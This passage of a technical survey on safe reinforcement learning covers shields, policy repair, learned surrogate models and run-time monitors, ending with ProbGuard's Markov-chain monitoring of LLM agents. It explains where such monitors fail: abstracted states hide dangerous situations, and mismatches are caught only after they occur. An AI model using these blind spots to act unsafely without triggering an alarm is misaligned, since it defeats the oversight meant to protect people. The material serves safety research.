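In adaptive cruise control with a lead car at constant speed, ReachECO repaired all five policies and proved them safe for unlimited time. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. When the researchers supplied the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, the repair took about 2 seconds and changed about 8% of the policy's actions. With the same information, repeated fine-tuning and verification took 25 seconds and changed 97% of the actions. Without that information, ReachECO took 19 seconds, and a fine-tuning method produced no policy that was completely safe even in simulation.

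ReachECO also certified three policies on a version of the spacecraft docking task. For the one with the most unsafe behaviour, it changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. On a car navigation task, the original policy had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs but didn't pass verification. Changing 39 cells took 42 seconds and was enough for the policy to pass. Some of those cells may have been false alarms, in which case changing them made the policy easier to verify but no safer.

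The backward search becomes slow when the mistake lies many steps before the failure. On a smaller set of cruise control starting states, recording the states from which failure was unavoidable cut ReachECO's running time from 163 seconds to 29. All the tasks had few dimensions.

### Collecting data without causing failures

An untrained agent may cause harm while collecting the data needed to learn a surrogate. Wang and Zhu address this in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* with VELM, a method that alternates between learning a surrogate and using it to restrict the agent.

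VELM's surrogate is a formula rather than a network. A search program combines sines, cosines and basic arithmetic until the formula fits the recorded transitions, and VELM adds an interval as wide as the largest error in the data. Formulas of this kind suit reachability tools, which lose accuracy quickly on neural surrogates. VELM then trains a neural policy in the surrogate and approximates it with a linear controller,

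a = K(t) · s + b(t),

whose coefficients change at each time step t. It adjusts the coefficients until a reachability tool proves the controller safe for the whole task. In the real environment, the neural policy may act freely as long as every predicted next state stays inside the controller's verified reachable set. Otherwise the linear controller acts.

If the surrogate's interval misses the real next state with probability at most δ at each step, the agent is still safe after t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. For δ = 0.001 and 200 steps, this bound is about 82%. VELM does not measure δ, but assumes that an interval wide enough for the recorded errors will also cover nearly all future ones. The first round of data collection has no protection because there is no surrogate yet.

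On ten control tasks, VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, an earlier shield that uses a neural surrogate and looks only a few steps ahead. VELM also interfered less, replacing 12% of actions on CartPole compared with 81% for SPICE. In most tasks its reward was similar to that of SAC, a standard algorithm with no safety mechanism.

Formulas are harder to find when a system has many dimensions or sudden contacts, such as a foot hitting the ground. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, use an ensemble of neural networks instead. Where the networks disagree, the surrogate probably lacks data. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, trains a safety filter to avoid both failures and these uncertain areas. In each state, the filter rules out some actions. If the policy chooses one of them, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted action.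 As new data arrive, the uncertain areas shrink and the filter permits more actions.

On CartPole and on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state dimensions, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods it was compared with. It failed at most once per training run on CartPole. A similar method without a filter earned more reward on both tasks. On Walker, Dyna-SAuR's reward stopped improving, apparently because the area where the model's predictions were certain expanded too slowly in so many dimensions. Dyna-SAuR has no formal guarantee for the real system. Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong prediction.

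### Detecting that the model is wrong

All of these shields depend on a model that may stop matching reality. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer proposed checking the model at every step. They first use a theorem prover to show that a set of permitted actions is safe under given equations of motion. The prover then helps generate two run-time monitors. The controller monitor checks whether an action is in the permitted set, and the model monitor checks whether the last observed transition fits the equations.

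In the one-number system with an error of at most 0.1, an action of −0.5 from state 1 should lead to a state between 0.4 and 0.6. If the next state is 0.8, the model is wrong and the proof no longer applies, so the agent may choose any action, including ones that would be forbidden under the model. In one variant, the agent earns reward for returning to states where the model works.

As long as the model monitor finds no mismatch, the agent is provably safe, even during training. In a cruise control simulation, Fulton and Platzer tested the trained policies from 12,848 starting states. After 100,000 training steps, the policy trained in the ordinary way crashed from 10,492 of them, while the policy trained with the monitors never crashed. But the monitored policy followed the lead car steadily from only 473 starting states, and from the others it fell too far behind the car.

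They then shifted the car's position at random in 5% of steps, which the model did not account for. The monitored policy crashed from 5 starts and the ordinary one from 10,561. With shifts in half of all steps, the monitored policy crashed from 41 starts, or 34 with the reward for returning to modelled states. The monitor can't prevent every crash because it detects a mismatch only after the transition has happened.

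### Markov chains learned from language-model agents

Some researchers now apply run-time model checking to agents built on large language models, which carry out tasks by choosing actions and using tools. Nobody can write down a transition function for such an agent and its surroundings, so the researchers learn one from execution traces (records of what the agent did).

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. As in predicate abstraction, each state is a combination of true-or-false facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Experts choose the facts. ProbGuard counts how often each state follows another. In the example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of the 184 transitions from the state where it was in the kitchen with the stove off, so that transition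 gets a probability of about 17%. Transitions that are physically possible but never occurred get a small probability.

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. While the agent works, a model checker calculates the probability that it will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard intervenes. In household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept task completion at 80% of its original level. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but it completed fewer tasks. In driving simulations, with a threshold that caused no false alarms, ProbGuard gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds before a violation.

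The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists task progress, memory and past tool calls among the things a state in such a model can describe. ProbGuard's states contain only the chosen facts, so they leave out the user's exact instructions, the agent's plan and anything in its memory that the experts didn't turn into a fact.

This can hide a dangerous situation. Suppose the stove is on and the agent is outside. In half of such cases, its plan includes going back, and it stays safe 95% of the time. In the other half, it has lost track of the cooking and stays safe 35% of the time. The chain gives both cases a 65% probability of staying safe, so with a threshold of 50% it raises no alarm in either. More traces would only make the 65% estimate more precise. ProbGuard's statistical analysis has the same limitation, because it bounds the error in the estimated transition probabilities, not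 the error from leaving something out of the states.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) offers a partial check, which tests whether the previous state helps to predict the next one when the current state is already known. If it does, the states are missing important information. The method worked on simulated traces but has not yet been validated on raw traces from standard agent benchmarks. Even a chain that passes describes only the agent that produced the traces, so changing the language model or the prompt would require new traces.
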